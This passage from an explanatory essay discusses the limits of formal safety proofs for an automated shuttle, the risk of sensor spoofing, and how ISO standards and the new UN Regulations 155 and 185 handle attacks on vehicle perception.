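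### The dispute over formal guarantees

Because premise 3 is so hard to secure, proving premise 1 may not be worth the trouble. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the popular Python testing tool Hypothesis, values formal verification as one method among several but thinks that many papers claim too much for it. A neural network with even a few billion parameters is far too large for current verification tools, and the real world is partly unknown. In Hatfield-Dodds's view, the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on direct *threat modelling*, which means asking what could go wrong and why we think it would or wouldn't.

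This describes the shuttle well. The proof replaces the question of whether the shuttle is safe with the questions of whether it is inside its domain and whether its readings are true. That can still be progress, because deciding whether a bus has passed the 10 km mark is much easier than predicting everything that might happen on a road. Threat modelling also fits inside the framework, because the set Y_A(x) is a mathematical threat model, and choosing it requires the work that Hatfield-Dodds recommends.

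A broader objection is that mathematical proofs apply to symbols, not physical objects. A proof can show that a Mars lander's software has no bugs of a certain kind, but not that its parachute will open. Predicting the physical outcome also requires accurate data about the starting conditions, which is often harder to obtain than the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because safety also depends on initial conditions that have to be inferred from observations. For the shuttle, the initial condition is its true state x and the observations are its readings y, so spoofing targets this inference.

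A passenger also cannot tell from a certificate whether the bus at the stop is the machine that the proof describes. Somebody may have replaced a sensor or put tape over a lens since the last inspection. Tamper-evident hardware would reduce the number of inspections needed but not eliminate them.

Supporters of formal guarantees can reply that engineers are free to design a system whose safety is easy to prove, rather than verify whatever system they are given. Some proofs about the physical world also don't require a detailed simulation. The energy bound on the shuttle's speed takes one line and holds for every possible drive down the hill. This reply is good where a simple physical limit is available, as with speed or the end of a wire, but it helps much less with a wet road or a person hidden from the lidar.

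Dalrymple and colleagues also answer that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens when the model is less reliable. That works for errors whose frequency engineers can estimate, but they can't estimate how often attacks will happen. Their stronger argument is that a developer who wants to prove safety has to state every assumption, so regulators and the public can challenge those they find unacceptable.

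The shuttle's makers might, for example, promise that on a trip beginning at the marked post at 0 km, the chance of injuring someone is at most a stated number. The promise would apply only if attackers falsify no more than one of three listed sensor groups and nobody stages a false scene on the road. A city official could reasonably ask why the promise excludes staged scenes when a projector is so easy to buy. This gap would be harder to find if the makers reported only that the shuttle had driven a million kilometres without an injury.

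### How the standards divide the task

Standards for road vehicles divide this work by the cause of the danger. ISO 21448, on the *safety of the intended functionality*, covers harm from a system that has no fault but is not good enough for its situation, such as a camera blinded by low sun. It also covers foreseeable misuse but not cybersecurity threats, which fall under ISO/SAE 21434. Under that standard, engineers identify possible attacks on a vehicle's electronic systems, rate the harm and feasibility of each, and decide how to treat the risk.

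Suppose a car brakes for a picture of a pedestrian on the back of a bus. The failure falls under ISO 21448 if the picture is an ordinary advertisement, but it is an attack if somebody designed the picture to stop cars. The camera receives the same light either way, so a domain check has to handle the picture whether or not it is an attack.

This division can leave a gap in the argument for premise 3. Safety engineers may calculate the rate of false acceptance from noise and weather and leave attacks to the security team. The security team may concentrate on the vehicle's computers and networks and take the domain check as given. Unless the two teams combine their work, nobody estimates how often a staged scene would make the check return "inside". The security standard doesn't give that rate either, because it rates how feasible an attack is from very low to high, not how often it would happen.

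UN Regulation No. 155 makes part of this work a legal requirement. It covers the approval of vehicles' cyber security and of the manufacturer's system for managing it. An annex to the consolidated text (Official Journal of the European Union, *UN Regulation No. 155*, 2025) lists threats that include false GNSS messages and manipulation of the information a sensor collects. It calls for the vehicle to verify the authenticity and integrity of messages, which would stop a crude forgery but not a relayed signal. In November 2022, SAE proposed GNSS-related changes to the regulation, and France submitted a review of how well it suited automated vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155*.

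### The new UN rules on automated driving

The rules approved in June 2026 are UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel global technical regulation, GTR No. 26. UN News reports that they set common safety requirements and a shared method for validating automated vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules, explained that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

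This approach suits the three-premise argument because a manufacturer can set out premise 3 and its evidence in the safety case. But much then depends on whether the assessor asks about spoofing. A related UN text on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, describes automated driving systems as capable of managing all situations "reasonably expected" within their ODD. It is debatable whether those situations include attacks. False satellite signals are reasonably expected near some borders, but a projected pedestrian on an ordinary street may be too rare to count until such an attack has occurred.

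The UN's cyber security group had a review of the new regulation's cyber requirements on its agenda for April 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs). The current wording on what manufacturers must report covers cases in which a safety-relevant electronic control unit, one of the vehicle's computers, has been "compromised". A later proposal would extend this to any cybersecurity threat identified to such a unit, and would align reporting with Regulation No. 155 where that applies (GlobalAutoRegs). A false scene in front of an intact camera doesn't compromise any computer, so it would not clearly fall under the current wording. The proposed wording is broader, but it still describes threats to the vehicle's electronics rather than to the accuracy of its readings.

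In October 2026, a new workshop on implementing the rules first met, and governments discussed amendments for a second phase. GlobalAutoRegs lists a British paper that found some requirements in Regulation No. 185 had no matching provision for assessing them, and another with open questions about what should happen after a vehicle leaves its ODD. Japan proposed examining end-to-end driving systems separately, partly because it is hard to trace the cause of an accident in them. This difficulty would also make it harder to establish after a crash whether a false reading was responsible.

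The rules will not apply in the same form everywhere. According to the United Nations notice, Regulation No. 185 fails only if more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object, but a party that objects is not bound by it. For the global technical regulation, each country decides how much to adopt into its own law, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. The proposed chapters include safety cases, work zones and remote assistance, but none is specifically about cyber security or false sensor readings. The public can comment until 31 July 2027.
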